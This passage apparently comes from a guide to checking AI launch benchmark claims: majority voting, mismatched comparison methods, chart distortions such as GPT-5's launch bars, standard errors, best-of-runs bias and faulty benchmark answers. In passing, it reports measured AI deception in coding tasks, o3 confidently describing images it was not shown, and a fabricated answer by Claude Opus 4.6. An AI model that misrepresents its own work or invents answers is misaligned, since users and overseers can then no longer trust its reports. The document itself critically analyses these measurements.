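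The vote usually helps even more, because wrong answers tend to differ from one another. An AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so many different wrong answers are possible. If the wrong attempts are spread evenly over four numbers, each gets about six votes against the right answer's 38, and the vote is almost certain to succeed. Even when the model gets a question right only 40% of the time, the vote can be nearly certain to pick the right answer.

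Voting can also lower a score. If a model gives the right answer 40% of the time and the same wrong answer the other 60%, the right answer wins an outright majority only about 4% of the time. The effect of voting therefore depends on how a model's errors are distributed, and a reader cannot correct for it by subtracting a standard number of points. On AIME 2025, voting added 16 points to Grok 3's score and about nine to Grok 3 mini's.

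Real attempts are not fully independent, so these figures are idealised. But they show why a gap between 93.3% and 86.6% is weak evidence about how two models compare when only one score comes from a vote. The vote also requires 64 answers per question, so a customer who gets one answer should look at the single-attempt score. A customer willing to pay for many answers should ask for every model's score with voting.

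OpenAI handled this better two months later, when it launched o4-mini. It gave both the model's single-attempt score on AIME 2025 (99.5%) and its consensus score (100%), and warned that the model's access to a computer makes the exam meaningfully easier.

A model can keep its lead when it is compared with rivals under equal conditions. At the launch of Grok 4 in July 2025, xAI reported 44.4% on Humanity's Last Exam for Grok 4 Heavy, a version in which several AI agents work on each problem. Scientific American's *New Grok 4 Takes on ‘Humanity’s Last Exam’* puts the next best models, from Google and OpenAI, at 26.9% and 24.9% with tools. Grok 4 with tools but without the extra agents scored 38.6%. Using that score reduces the lead over Google's model from 17.5 points to 11.7, which is still large.

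### Gemini Ultra on MMLU

Google had made a similar comparison in December 2023, when it announced its Gemini Ultra model. It used MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects from law to biology. Its product page showed Gemini Ultra at 90.0% and OpenAI's GPT-4 at 86.4%, with a note that GPT-4's evaluation used "different prompting techniques".

GPT-4's score was "5-shot", meaning the prompt contained five worked examples before the question and the model answered once. For Gemini Ultra, Google used a method it called CoT@32, in which the model reasoned through each question 32 times. If enough of the answers agreed, Google counted the most common one. Otherwise, it counted the model's direct answer, given without written reasoning. Google chose the required level of agreement using a separate set of questions.

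The technical report, Google's *Gemini*, contains the figures for a fair comparison. Google had run GPT-4 through OpenAI's API with the same 32-sample method.

| Method | Gemini Ultra | GPT-4 | Gemini's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both with CoT@32 | 90.04% | 87.29% | +2.75 points |
| Both 5-shot | 83.7% | 86.4% | −2.7 points |
| Mixed, as on the product page | 90.0% | 86.4% | +3.6 points |

Gemini Ultra won under one method and GPT-4 under the other, by almost the same margin. The more elaborate method, which gave each model 32 tries, added more than six points to Gemini's score and less than one to GPT-4's. Google could fairly have claimed that Gemini was ahead when both models used that method. Its product page instead compared Gemini's score under the elaborate method with GPT-4's score under the simpler one, which added about a point to Gemini's lead and hid the fact that the ranking depended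 on the method.

*Google's Multimodal Challenger* rightly called the comparison misleading, but wrongly described the 32 samples as 32 examples in the prompt. It also questioned whether the rival model was current, because OpenAI had already released GPT-4 Turbo, while Gemini Ultra was not yet available to customers.

Microsoft, OpenAI's partner, responded within about a week by combining several prompting techniques to get 90.10% from GPT-4, just above Gemini Ultra's 90.04%. The Decoder's *Microsoft puts GPT-4 ahead of Gemini Ultra again, using Google's own tricks* concludes that the two models were about level and that the small differences mattered more for publicity than in practice. Interconnects' *Big Tech's LLM evals are just marketing* objects that Google had been able to run GPT-4, but Microsoft had no access to Gemini Ultra and so could not know what it would score with the same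 prompts.

### Who produced the rival's score

A company that runs a rival's model on a test has no commercial reason to look for the settings that suit that model. Copying the rival's published score avoids this problem, but the rival may have used a different version of the test.

The Claude scores in OpenAI's table for GPT-6 Astra were produced differently from row to row. On the computer-use test OSWorld 2.0, OpenAI used Claude scores obtained under the official settings rather than with the modified tasks and grading in Anthropic's system card. On BenchCAD, the Claude scores reflect three modifications that Anthropic describes in that card. On HealthBench Professional, OpenAI ran the Claude models itself, and Opus 5 answered any question that Fable 5.1 refused, so Fable 5.1's score partly measures Opus 5. Each choice is defensible, and OpenAI discloses all of them in the footnotes.

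The rival's developer is often the first to object to a comparison. When the French company Mistral launched OCR 4, a model that reads documents, in June 2026, the developer of a competing system said that the comparison understated that system's score and left out another system. Readers can check for an omission by looking at the table, but they need the settings or a rerun to check a disputed score, because the developer disputing it also has a commercial interest.

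A company has the most control over a comparison when it wrote the test. Meta's October 2026 chart for Muse Wonder puts the model first on MemoryBench with 85.6, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 at 81.5 and GPT-6 Astra at 81.4. The Stochastic Parrot's *Meta's Chart Has Muse Wonder 4.1 Points Ahead on Its Own Benchmark* (2026) reports that MemoryBench is internal to Meta and that Meta's description does not give the number of test items. The site is machine-run and uses Claude Opus 5 as its judge, so it is not neutral either, but the missing number is still a problem. If the scores are shares of items answered correctly, a 4.1-point lead could easily be chance on a test of 100 items but probably not on one of 1,000.

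The site's own 24-item memory test did not help check the claim, because all four models that took it got full marks and the site could not run Muse Wonder. In Meta's fourteen-row table, the version of Muse Wonder sold through the API beats Opus 5.5 on five rows and loses on nine, so someone who read only the MemoryBench chart would expect a stronger model than API customers get. A larger version, Muse Wonder Full, wins eight and loses six, but Meta offers it only to subscribers of its coding product.

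### Who the humans are

Comparisons with people are harder to check, because "human" can mean a beginner, a graduate or the best specialist in a field. OpenAI announced in March 2023 that GPT-4 had passed a simulated bar exam, the US licensing test for lawyers, with a score around the top 10% of candidates. Eric Martínez found in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance* (2024) that this percentile was consistent with a comparison to the February exam in Illinois, where many candidates are retaking the test after failing in July and score lower than candidates overall.

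Martínez then compared the same GPT-4 score with other groups of test takers. Among candidates in a July sitting, it was below the 69th percentile. Among first-time test takers, it was at about the 62nd percentile overall and the 42nd on the essays. Among those who passed, the people who become lawyers, it was at about the 48th percentile overall and the 15th on the essays. Depending on the comparison group, the same score can be described as "better than 90% of test takers" or "about as good as a typical new lawyer on the exam, and much worse at the essays".

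Google claimed that Gemini Ultra was the first model to outperform human experts on MMLU, but the expert level of 89.8% was an estimate. The benchmark's makers did not test a group of experts on all 57 subjects. Where MMLU drew on real exams with known results, they used the accuracy of candidates at the 95th percentile, and elsewhere they made an educated guess. Gemini Ultra's 90.04% was 0.24 points above the estimate, too little to matter when part of the baseline is a guess. With the ordinary 5-shot prompt, the model scored about six points below the estimate.

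The Astra launch in September 2026 included two newer kinds of comparison with people. In one, Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize concluded from Astra's efficient play on ARC-AGI-3 that the model was "effectively reaching human parity" on the benchmark. This baseline is better than MMLU's because people played the games, but those players were untrained. The claim is also about how efficiently someone learns a small unfamiliar game, so it does not show parity with people at their jobs.

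OpenAI's announcement also compares Astra with professionals. It quotes Niko Grupen of the legal AI company Harvey, who says Astra approaches legal work "the way a discerning lawyer does". He is describing Harvey's early testing of Astra against GPT-5.6 Sol and gives no score for any lawyer. To support a claim of expert-level work, OpenAI or Harvey would have to give lawyers and the model the same files and time, and have graders mark the results without knowing who wrote them.

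### How common selective comparison is

These cases came to light because they looked bad, so they can't show how launches usually go. Some companies publish tables in which rivals beat them. In August 2026, xAI published a table for Grok 4.6 that covered ten benchmarks, with the best score on each in bold. Onyx Digital Intelligence's *The table was honest* (2026) counts seven bold scores for rivals, five for Claude Fable 5 and two for GPT-5.6 Sol. xAI states in a footnote that it used the best self-reported or publicly available result for each rival, which tends to favour the rivals.

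Even this table from xAI leaves out a strong competitor, Claude Opus 5. Opus 5 led the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an outside average of several tests, with a score of about 63, ahead of Fable 5 at 62 and Grok 4.6 at 61. Musk then called Grok 4.6 "objectively #1 when considering intelligence, speed & cost". The cost argument is sound, since by Artificial Analysis's blended measure, running its index cost $0.84 with Grok 4.6 and $2.34 with Opus 5. But the overall ranking depends on how much weight a buyer gives to each quality.

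OpenAI's table for Astra has 27 rows with at least one rival's score, and a rival leads in five of them. On the Artificial Analysis index, Astra scores 61.2, behind three Claude models, the best of which scores 65.7. Google's 2023 page for Gemini also included a clear loss on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, where Gemini scored 87.8% and GPT-4 scored 95.3%. Publishing losses is evidence of some candour about the listed results, but readers still have to check for missing tests and rivals.

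In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind looked for selective reporting across the industry. They first put models and benchmarks on one scale, using 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Their formula is score(m, b) = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b)), where C_m is the capability of model m, D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b, and α_b sets how quickly scores on that benchmark rise with capability. The function σ is an S-shaped curve from 0% to 100%, so a model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%.

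They then split benchmarks into those for which at least one of eight leading developers had publicly reported its own model's score and those for which none had. To keep the groups similar in difficulty, they used only benchmarks from 2024 or later, which left nine reported and ten unreported ones. They estimated each model's capability separately from each group, using one shared benchmark to put the estimates on the same scale, and repeated this with different shared benchmarks. If developers train for the benchmarks they report, or report only those on which their models do well, models should look more capable on the reported group.

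They did, but only by 0.12 units, or roughly two and a half months of progress at the best models' rate of about 0.55 units a year. To see whether chance could explain the gap, Ho and colleagues split the benchmarks at random 100 times for each shared benchmark. The p-values, which estimate how often a random split would produce a gap at least as large, ranged from 0.1 to 0.37 and averaged 0.22. The researchers found no statistically significant evidence that developers were optimising for benchmarks or reporting them strategically.

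This is useful evidence against published scores being wildly inflated everywhere, but weaker evidence that selection is rare. With only 19 benchmarks, the test could easily miss a modest effect, and the gap it found is in the direction a sceptic would predict. Google DeepMind, one of the eight developers, paid for the work and employs two of its five authors.

The sorting rule also misses much of what happens at a launch. A single report by one company puts a benchmark in the first group for every model from every developer, so a company could publish a benchmark when its model wins and drop it when its model loses without changing the groups. A developer may also stop publishing a test for an innocent reason. Agarwal and Jain found that the leading developers in their survey no longer reported MMLU, on which top models had run out of room to improve. The method also does not cover the choice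 of rival or an unequal number of attempts, which were the faults in the Gemini and Grok 3 comparisons.

A company could favour its own model by choosing which benchmarks to report, even if every number is correct. Claude models did better than the same model of capability predicted on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which uses images, while Gemini models tended to do the opposite. A launch table made up mostly of coding tests would therefore favour Anthropic, and one made up mostly of image tests would favour Google. A buyer who needs both should check whether the table leaves out kinds of work as well as rival models.

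## Checking the chart and the margin of error

A fair comparison can still mislead if the chart exaggerates the gap, or if the gap is small enough to be due to chance. Most launch charts print a score on each bar, so a reader can check the bars against the scores in a few minutes. To check whether the gap could be due to chance, the reader needs one formula and the number of questions in the test.

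### How to check a chart

1. Read the printed numbers and write them down before comparing the heights.
2. Measure each bar, on paper or in a screenshot, and divide its height by its number. If the axis starts at zero, the result should be the same for every bar. If one bar is out of line with the rest, either its height or its label is wrong.
3. Find where the axis starts and ends. If the chart has no marked axis, two correctly drawn bars are enough to work out the start. For values v₁ and v₂ and heights h₁ and h₂, the axis starts at (h₁v₂ − h₂v₁)/(h₁ − h₂). Bars 149 and 91 pixels tall, labelled 74.9% and 69.1%, give a start of 60%.
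4. Check whether a high score is good. On tests of deception or factual errors, the better model has the shorter bar.
5. Look for error bars and for a caption that defines them. They may stand for one standard error, a 95% range (about two standard errors either way) or the spread between repeated runs. If there are none, estimate the standard error from the number of questions.

### The GPT-5 launch charts

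OpenAI introduced GPT-5 in a livestream on 7 August 2025. Five minutes in, it showed a bar chart of scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems that a model has to fix. Kellogg described the chart in a Bluesky thread. GPT-5 had a stacked bar, with 52.8% without thinking and another 22.1 points with thinking, for a total of 74.9%. OpenAI's older models o3 and GPT-4o had single bars, labelled 69.1% and 30.8%.

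FlowingData's *OpenAI botches the charts in GPT-5 introduction* (2025) points out that the bars for 69.1% and 30.8% were the same height, and that the bar for 52.8% was taller than both. Futurism's *Off the Charts* describes the 52.8% bar as nearly twice as tall as the 69.1% bar. These descriptions suggest that only o3's bar, the one for 69.1%, was wrong, and that it was drawn as if o3 had scored 30.8%. If the other two models' bars were to scale, the 52.8% section of GPT-5's bar would be 1.7 times as tall as the 30.8% bar, close to Futurism's description. GPT-5's full bar would then be 2.4 times as tall as o3's, for a score only 8% higher.

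Half an hour into the GPT-5 launch video, OpenAI showed a chart of "coding deception" with printed rates of 50.0% for GPT-5 and 47.4% for o3. But o3's bar was roughly three times as tall, according to PC Gamer's *OpenAI's performance charts in the GPT-5 launch video are such a mess*. The same slide had results from a second test, in which OpenAI removed the images from questions about images. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5* reports that o3 still gave confident answers about the missing images 86.7% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-5. PC Gamer found those two bars in proportion. A viewer who trusted the bars could therefore have estimated GPT-5's coding-deception rate at about a third of 47.4%, or 16%. OpenAI later corrected the printed 50.0% to 16.5%.

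OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the episode a "mega chart screwup". He explained on Reddit that the coding chart had the right numbers but inaccurate bars, and that another slide had wrong numbers. He blamed human error in the last hours before the livestream, when "people were working late and were very tired". Tech.co's *OpenAI Apologizes for ‘Mega Chart Screwup’ from GPT-5 Launch* reports his explanation and an apology from the company's official account for an "unintentional chart crime". Several writers suspected that GPT-5 had made the charts itself, and Tech.co notes that readers have only Altman's word that it did not.

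One error favored GPT-5 and the other hurt it, which fits his account better than a plan to deceive. The short o3 bar made GPT-5's lead in coding look enormous. The wrong label on the second slide made GPT-5 look slightly more deceptive than o3, when its actual rate was about a third of o3's. Tech.co wrongly describes the deception chart as flattering to GPT-5.

OpenAI quickly replaced the charts in its blog post, and Kellogg's thread already mentions a correction to the first one. But after the blog post had been fixed, PC Gamer found the launch video still on OpenAI's YouTube channel with both faulty charts.

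### The Claude Opus 5 charts

Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5 on 24 July 2026. Several charts in its announcement, *Introducing Claude Opus 5*, plot performance at each effort setting, many of them against cost per task. On 26 July, the page had no correction notice for any of these charts.

A chart of score against cost lets readers compare scores at the same cost, or the costs of beating the same score. Anthropic makes both comparisons. On Zapier's AutomationBench, a test of business tasks, it claims a pass rate about 1.5 times that of the next-best model at the same cost. On the computer-use test OSWorld 2.0, it claims that Opus 5 beats Fable 5's best result at just over a third of the cost. Readers should also check whether the cost axis is logarithmic, because equal distances on such an axis represent equal multiples, so a model that costs ten times as much may sit only a few centimetres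 to the right.

Ratios like "1.5 times" should also come with the underlying scores. The table that OpenAI published for GPT-6 Astra six weeks later lists Opus 5 at 26.9% on AutomationBench and the best other model of July, GPT-5.6 Sol, at 18.1%. The ratio is 1.49, so Anthropic's figure is accurate, at least for each model's best score. The scores also show that Opus 5 failed nearly three-quarters of the tasks. Anthropic also writes that Opus 5 comes "within 0.5%" of Fable 5's peak on CursorBench, a coding test, without specifying whether it means half a percentage point or half a percent of Fable's score. The difference hardly matters there, but it would for a claim of a 10% improvement.

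### The lie factor

The information designer Edward Tufte proposed the "lie factor" to measure how far a chart exaggerates. It is the size of the difference shown in the chart divided by the size of the difference in the data. An accurate bar chart has a lie factor of 1.

GPT-5's 74.9% is 8.4% higher than o3's 69.1%, since 5.8/69.1 = 0.084. On an axis that starts at 60, the bars are 14.9 and 9.1 units tall, so GPT-5's bar is 64% taller. The lie factor is 64/8.4, or about 7.6. For two bars, the lie factor simplifies to b/(b − t), where b is the lower score and t is the start of the axis, so the exaggeration depends only on b and t and grows as t approaches b.

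| Axis starts at | GPT-5's bar is taller by | Lie factor |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.4% | 1 |
| 50 | 30% | 3.6 |
| 60 | 64% | 7.6 |
| 68 | 527% | 63 |

By the same measure, the chart in the livestream had a lie factor of about 17, assuming only the o3 bar was wrong. With accurate bars, the axis would have to start at about 65 to exaggerate the gap that much.

Starting the axis at zero is a good rule for bar charts, because readers compare the lengths of the bars, but it can hide a difference that matters. *Truncating the Y-Axis* (Correll, Bertini and Franconeri, 2019) reproduces a chart of global temperature with an axis that starts at 0 degrees Fahrenheit, which flattens a century of warming into an almost level line. Similarly, a rise in a benchmark score from 98% to 99% is barely visible on a full axis, yet it halves the number of failures.

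A company can handle this by charting the error rate, again from zero. On Aider polyglot, a test of code editing, GPT-5 scored 88.0% and o3 79.6%. The score rose by about 11%, while the error rate fell from 20.4% to 12.0%, a drop of 41%. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025) reports this as a one-third reduction in errors, which understates the drop shown in its own table. It is legitimate to report either the rise in score or the fall in errors, but someone comparing two launches should use the same measure for both.

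### What shortened axes do to readers

Experiments agree that a shortened axis makes a difference look bigger. They disagree about how much harm follows.

Correll and colleagues showed 40 people bar and line charts with axes starting at 0%, 25% or 50%, and asked them to rate the change on a five-point scale. Starting at 25% instead of zero raised the average rating by 0.36 points. The effect was much the same for line and bar charts. In a second experiment, with 32 people, some charts had a visible break in the axis and bars, or bars that faded out at the bottom, to signal that part was missing. Neither design significantly changed the ratings.

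The third experiment, with 25 people, is the most useful for reading launch charts. Participants had to type in the value of each bar before rating the change. They were no worse at reading the size of the change when more of the axis was missing, but they still rated it as more severe. Someone can read both scores correctly and still exaggerate the gap's importance, so it helps to put the difference into words ("six more tasks in every hundred") before judging it.

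*Debunking strategies for misleading bar charts* (Wijnker, Smeets and colleagues, 2022) found a larger effect among 441 American adults. Participants rated the difference between two bars from 0 ("very small") to 100 ("very big"), when the real difference was always between 10% and 20%. People who saw a shortened axis gave ratings about 32 points higher than the typical rating from people who saw the same data on a full axis. Ratings fell by 12 points on average after participants saw a correction, and a redrawn chart worked better than a written warning or a hint about the axis. A week later, the same people rated the misleading charts only 6 points lower than they had at first, whichever correction they had seen. OpenAI's replacement charts were therefore the right sort of correction, but they probably only partly corrected the false impression, even for viewers who saw them.

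Training doesn't offer much protection either. In five studies reported in *Truncating Bar Graphs Persistently Misleads Viewers* (Yang, Restrepo and Stanley, 2019), 83.5% of participants judged differences to be larger on shortened axes, and the effect persisted after the researchers explained it to them. PhD students were susceptible too, and those in quantitative fields were only slightly more resistant. One possible reason is that people notice the shortened axis but take it as given, as participants often did in *Debunking misleading graphs effectively*, a study of young adults with vocational education.

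Other results are more reassuring. *Misleading graphs in context* describes a randomised experiment that showed line graphs to a representative American sample. The story around a graph affected people's decisions more than its axis did. The axis did distort estimates of percentages, but mainly among people who scored poorly on a graph-reading test. Yang and colleagues had found no such link with graph-reading skill. The studies used different charts and asked different questions, which may explain the conflict.

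Long and Kay (2024), in *To Cut or Not To Cut?*, tested 122 people on tasks with right and wrong answers. A shortened axis made almost no difference when people judged which of two pairs of bars had the larger gap in points. But when they judged which pair had the larger percentage change and the shortening had reversed the visual order, the share of correct answers fell by about 12.5 percentage points (95% range 5.5 to 19.5).

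A chart of old and new models can easily produce such a reversal. Suppose scores rise from 80 to 90 on a mathematics test (a 12.5% increase) and from 60 to 67 on a coding test (an 11.7% increase). If the axis starts at 50, the mathematics bar grows from 30 units to 40, or 33%, and the coding bar grows from 10 to 17, or 70%, so coding looks like the bigger relative improvement. Any axis that starts above about 13 will have this effect.

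### How much of a score is chance

The standard error of a score is √(p(1−p)/n), where p is the share of tasks solved and n is the number of tasks, so it shrinks as a test gets longer. For a score of 74.9%, it is 1.9 points on a test with 500 tasks and 7.9 points on one with 30, such as the two AIME papers from one year combined. A margin of two standard errors either way is about 4 points on the long test and 16 on the short one, and halving either margin takes four times as many tasks.

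These figures are approximate. The two-standard-error rule works poorly on short tests when scores are near 0% or 100%. The formula also assumes that tasks are independent, but many SWE-bench Verified tasks come from the same software projects. A model that understands one project well may solve several of its tasks together, in which case the real margin is wider.

When GPT-5 came out, its closest rival on SWE-bench Verified was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, which scored 74.5%. The 0.4-point gap between them is two tasks in 500, or about a fifth of one standard error, which is too small to be a reasonable basis for choosing between the models. GPT-5's lead over o3 was 5.8 points. The standard error of the difference between two separate scores is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors, and here it is 2.9 points. The lead is therefore exactly two standard errors, which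 is borderline.

### Comparing two models on the same tasks

That calculation overstates the uncertainty in the gap between the models' scores if they took the same test, because an unusually easy set of tasks raises both scores and leaves the gap much the same. A paired comparison removes this shared luck by counting only the tasks that one model solved and the other failed.

If, of n tasks, the new model alone solved b and the old model alone solved c, the gap is (b − c)/n and its standard error is √(b + c − (b − c)²/n)/n. OpenAI did not publish task-by-task results for GPT-5 and o3 in its launch post, so b and c are unknown, but b − c must be about 28. If the models disagreed on 60 tasks, with GPT-5 alone solving 44 and o3 alone solving 16, the standard error would be 1.6 points and the lead would be well beyond chance. If they disagreed on 120, split 74 to 46, the standard error would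 be 2.3 points. The standard error of 2.9 points corresponds to about 193 disagreements, the number expected if the two models' successes were independent. Two models from the same company probably agree more than that, so GPT-5's lead over o3 is probably real.

When a test is short and one model is nearly perfect, a reader can do most of the paired comparison from the published totals. On FrontierMath Tier 4, Astra's 97.6% is 40 of 41 problems and Claude Fable 5.1's 87.8% is 36. If Fable also missed the one problem Astra missed, the models disagreed on four problems, all in Astra's favour. If Fable solved it, they disagreed on six, five of them in Astra's favour. If the models were equally good, each disagreement would be equally likely to favour either one, and a split at least as lopsided would occur 12.5% of the time in the first case and 22% in the second. Astra's ten-point lead over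 Fable could therefore be luck. Its lead over Claude Opus 5, which solved 30 problems, is very unlikely to be, since the corresponding chances are 0.2% and 0.6%.

The same approach helps with claims that a model has become worse. In 2026 a benchmark called BridgeBench appeared to show a sharp drop for Claude Opus 4.6, but BeInCrypto reports that the old score came from six tasks and the new one from 30. On the six tasks in both versions, the score fell from 87.6% to 85.4%. A critic named Calcraft traced most of that change to a single fabricated answer, with no repeated runs to show whether it would happen again.

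### The 23 missing tasks

OpenAI calculated GPT-5's score of 74.9% on SWE-bench Verified without 23 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, and gave two slightly different reasons in the same post. Under the chart, OpenAI writes that the solutions to these tasks "did not reliably pass" on its infrastructure. Under the results table, it writes that the tasks "could not run" there. PC Gamer reports that some observers, including Elon Musk, wondered whether the omission had put GPT-5 ahead of Claude Opus 4.1.

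GPT-5's score of 74.9% on 477 tasks means it solved about 357. If it had failed all 23 missing tasks, its score on the full 500 would be about 71.5%, and if it had passed them all, about 76.1%. To match Opus 4.1's 74.5%, it would have to solve roughly 15 of the 23, or two-thirds. The omission could therefore have changed which model ranked first, though a 0.4-point lead meant little anyway.

OpenAI left the same 23 tasks out of the scores for GPT-5 and o3. Even if o3 had solved all 23 and GPT-5 none, GPT-5 would still lead, 71.5% to 70.5%.

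The low end of the range is more a worst case than a likely result. If a task's own reference solution fails on a company's machines, a correct answer from the model may fail too, and counting it as wrong would penalize the model for a problem with the machines. The benchmark's other flaws affect every model's score. OpenAI published the names of the 23 tasks it omitted, so anyone with Anthropic's task-by-task results could rescore Opus 4.1 on the remaining 477 and compare the models fairly. If a company doesn't list the tasks it omits, readers can only calculate the lowest and highest possible scores.

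### Reporting the best of several runs

OpenAI notes under the Astra tables that scores are "the maximum at any effort", which raises a different statistical problem. A model may really do better at one effort level than another. On the puzzle test ARC-AGI-2, ARC Prize measured Claude Opus 5 at 88.3% with high effort and 90.4% with max, though both settings scored 97.5% on the easier ARC-AGI-1. The testing company Vals.ai found a larger gap on a programming benchmark, where Opus 5 scored 76.7% at low effort and 82% at medium, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5*.

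But the highest of several scores is also partly luck, as with the private variants on LMArena. Suppose effort makes no difference, and the model always solves 60% of the tasks, never solves 10%, and has an even chance on each of the other 30%. Its true score is 75%. On a 30-question test, it has an even chance on nine questions, so its score varies from run to run with a standard deviation of five points. The best of six runs will average about 81%, six points too high. On a 500-task test, the standard deviation is only 1.2 points, and the best of six runs will average about 1.5 points too high.

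Six is a realistic number, since ARC Prize ran Astra at six effort levels. With the developer's memory features on, Astra's ARC-AGI-3 scores averaged 98.3%. OpenAI printed the best score, 99.9%, which did not come from the highest effort level. Luck probably accounts for some of the 1.6-point difference. The difference is trivial compared with Astra's lead on ARC-AGI-3, but it is larger than Astra's 1.1-point lead over Sol on the web-search test BrowseComp.

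When a table lists every model's best score, the bias cancels out only if all the models had the same number of tries. If the runs are equally noisy, the best of two is on average 0.56 standard deviations too high, and the best of six is 1.27 too high. Opus 5 had only one try on ARC-AGI-3, so its score doesn't have this bias.

A company can avoid the problem by choosing the setting before it sees any scores, or by choosing it on one set of tasks and reporting the result on another. It can also average repeated runs. Anthropic says in a footnote to the Opus 5 launch that its effort chart for Frontier-Bench, a coding test, shows the mean of five attempts per task. OpenAI also seems to have averaged its GPT-5 result of 74.9% on 477 tasks, because solving 357 tasks would give 74.8% and solving 358 would give 75.1%. Averaging removes much of the luck between runs, but not the luck in which tasks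 the benchmark contains, so repeating a 30-question test doesn't reduce the error that comes from having only 30 questions.

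## Checking the benchmark itself

A benchmark score can mislead readers even when a company runs the test carefully, compares models fairly, and reports and charts the results accurately. The benchmark may have wrong answers, or its questions may have leaked into the training data. Readers usually can't inspect the questions themselves, but they can look up what others have found.

| Fault in the benchmark | Effect on scores | What to check |
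|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers or unfair grading | Usually lowers them | Has anyone audited the test, and did the company run the corrected version? |
| Leaked questions | Raises them | Were the questions online before the model's training ended? Does the model do as well on new or hidden ones? |
| Too easy for current models | Pushes the leaders together near the top | Is the room above the best score larger than the share of faulty questions? |
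| An owner with an interest in the result | May raise the owner's | Who paid for the questions, and who can see the answers? |

### Wrong answers in FrontierMath

In May 2026, Epoch AI disclosed on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the benchmark's problems. Epoch believed that most of the flags were right and promised a corrected set after a thorough human review. FrontierMath had looked safer than most benchmarks because expert mathematicians wrote and vetted the problems and a program checks each answer.

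The corrected version came out on 12 June. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* reports errors in 42% of the problems. According to its changelog, Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12, a total of 147 of the original 350. The hardest tier had a similar error rate to the rest, with errors in 19 of its 50 problems.

Scores rose after the correction, but the ranking of models barely changed. For example, if the answer key is wrong for a third of the problems, spread evenly over the test, a model that can solve 90% of the problems will score 60%, and a model that can solve 60% will score 40%. Correcting the key raises their scores to 90% and 60%. The gap grows from 20 points to 30, but the order stays the same because the errors had lowered both scores by the same proportion. The order is likely to change only if two models were close to begin with, or if the errors are concentrated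 in a field where one of them is stronger.

The old FrontierMath rankings are therefore probably right, but the old scores probably underestimate how much difficult mathematics AI could do. A chart should not mix scores from the original and corrected versions. Setting GPT-6 Astra's 97.6% on the corrected hardest tier beside an older model's score on the original would exaggerate the advance. If all 19 faulty problems in that tier had wrong answers in the key, a perfect mathematician would have scored only 62% on the original.

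Almost all of the problems are private, so outsiders could not find the errors, which remained for about a year and a half after Epoch announced the benchmark.

### Auditing benchmarks with AI

In *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026), Wang, Bianchi and colleagues used AI to look for faults in 168 benchmarks. To find the tests that matter at launches, they reviewed the release reports for five models, including Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, and kept benchmarks cited in at least two. They added others from papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025, a machine-learning conference, so their overall figures also cover many tests that launch pages rarely mention.

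The tool first gathers each task's instructions, files, grading tests and reference answer. An AI agent running on Opus 4.7 then looks for problems in the instructions, the computer environment and the grading. It must imagine giving only the instructions to five experienced developers and judge whether most of them could reliably produce a solution that passes. If they could do so with some extra work, such as consulting documentation, the issue is minor. If no amount of expertise would make up for the missing or misleading information, the issue is major. A task that is clear but very hard counts as clean.

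The tool reported a major issue in 25.7% of 34,285 tasks and only minor issues in another 15.1%. Mathematics had the lowest rate of major issues (13.2%) and safety tests the highest (42.2%). The rates for individual benchmarks are more useful to someone reading a launch page.

| Benchmark | Tasks audited | Tasks with a major issue |
|---|---|---|
| GDPval (professional work) | 220 | 80 (36%) |
| Aider polyglot (code editing) | 225 | 77 (34%) |
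| Humanity's Last Exam (academic questions) | 500 | 137 (27%) |
| OSWorld-Verified (computer use) | 369 | 60 (16%) |
| SWE-bench Pro (software problems) | 731 | 85 (12%) |
| Terminal-Bench 2 (command-line work) | 89 | 5 (6%) |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 500 | 21 (4%) |
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 198 | 5 (3%) |

Wang and colleagues checked the AI auditor for false alarms and missed faults. Reviewers examined by hand 56 of the major issues it flagged, taken from 12 prominent benchmarks. They confirmed 73% under a strict standard and 91% when partial matches counted. If the strict rate held everywhere, the share of tasks with a major issue would fall from 25.7% to about 19%. This adjustment is rough because one task can have several issues.

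To see what the tool missed, the researchers compared its findings with repairs that the maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2 had proposed independently. Excluding some routine fixes, the repairs addressed 21 separate issues. The tool had found 14 of them, or 17 counting partial matches. It had an advantage in this comparison because it could also read records of AI agents attempting the tasks. The rates in the table come from a simpler audit that read only the task files. When the researchers tried both methods on eight benchmarks, the simpler audit found fewer major issues.

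Removing the tasks with issues raised average scores on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2 by nearly 10% and changed some rankings. The rise alone doesn't prove that the tasks were faulty, since removing any set of tasks that models often fail will raise their scores. An auditor that has seen an agent fail may also be too quick to blame the task. Wang and colleagues tested for this bias and concluded that it did not explain the extra findings. Rankings can change easily because leading models often have very similar scores on these tests, as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 did on SWE-bench Verified.

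### Why OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 to clean up an earlier benchmark, SWE-bench. It had three software engineers review each of 1,699 problems from the original and kept 500. Scores on the new benchmark became a standard part of model launches. In February 2026, OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* that it had stopped reporting these scores, and it recommended that other developers do the same.

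The tasks come from open-source projects, and the model writes its fix without seeing the tests that will grade it. OpenAI chose 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs and had at least six engineers review each one. They found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%). In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests were too narrow and rejected working solutions. One task's tests required a function called "get_annotation", which the task description never mentions. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things the description had not asked for, such as fixes for three bugs when the description covered only one. Another 5.1% had other problems.

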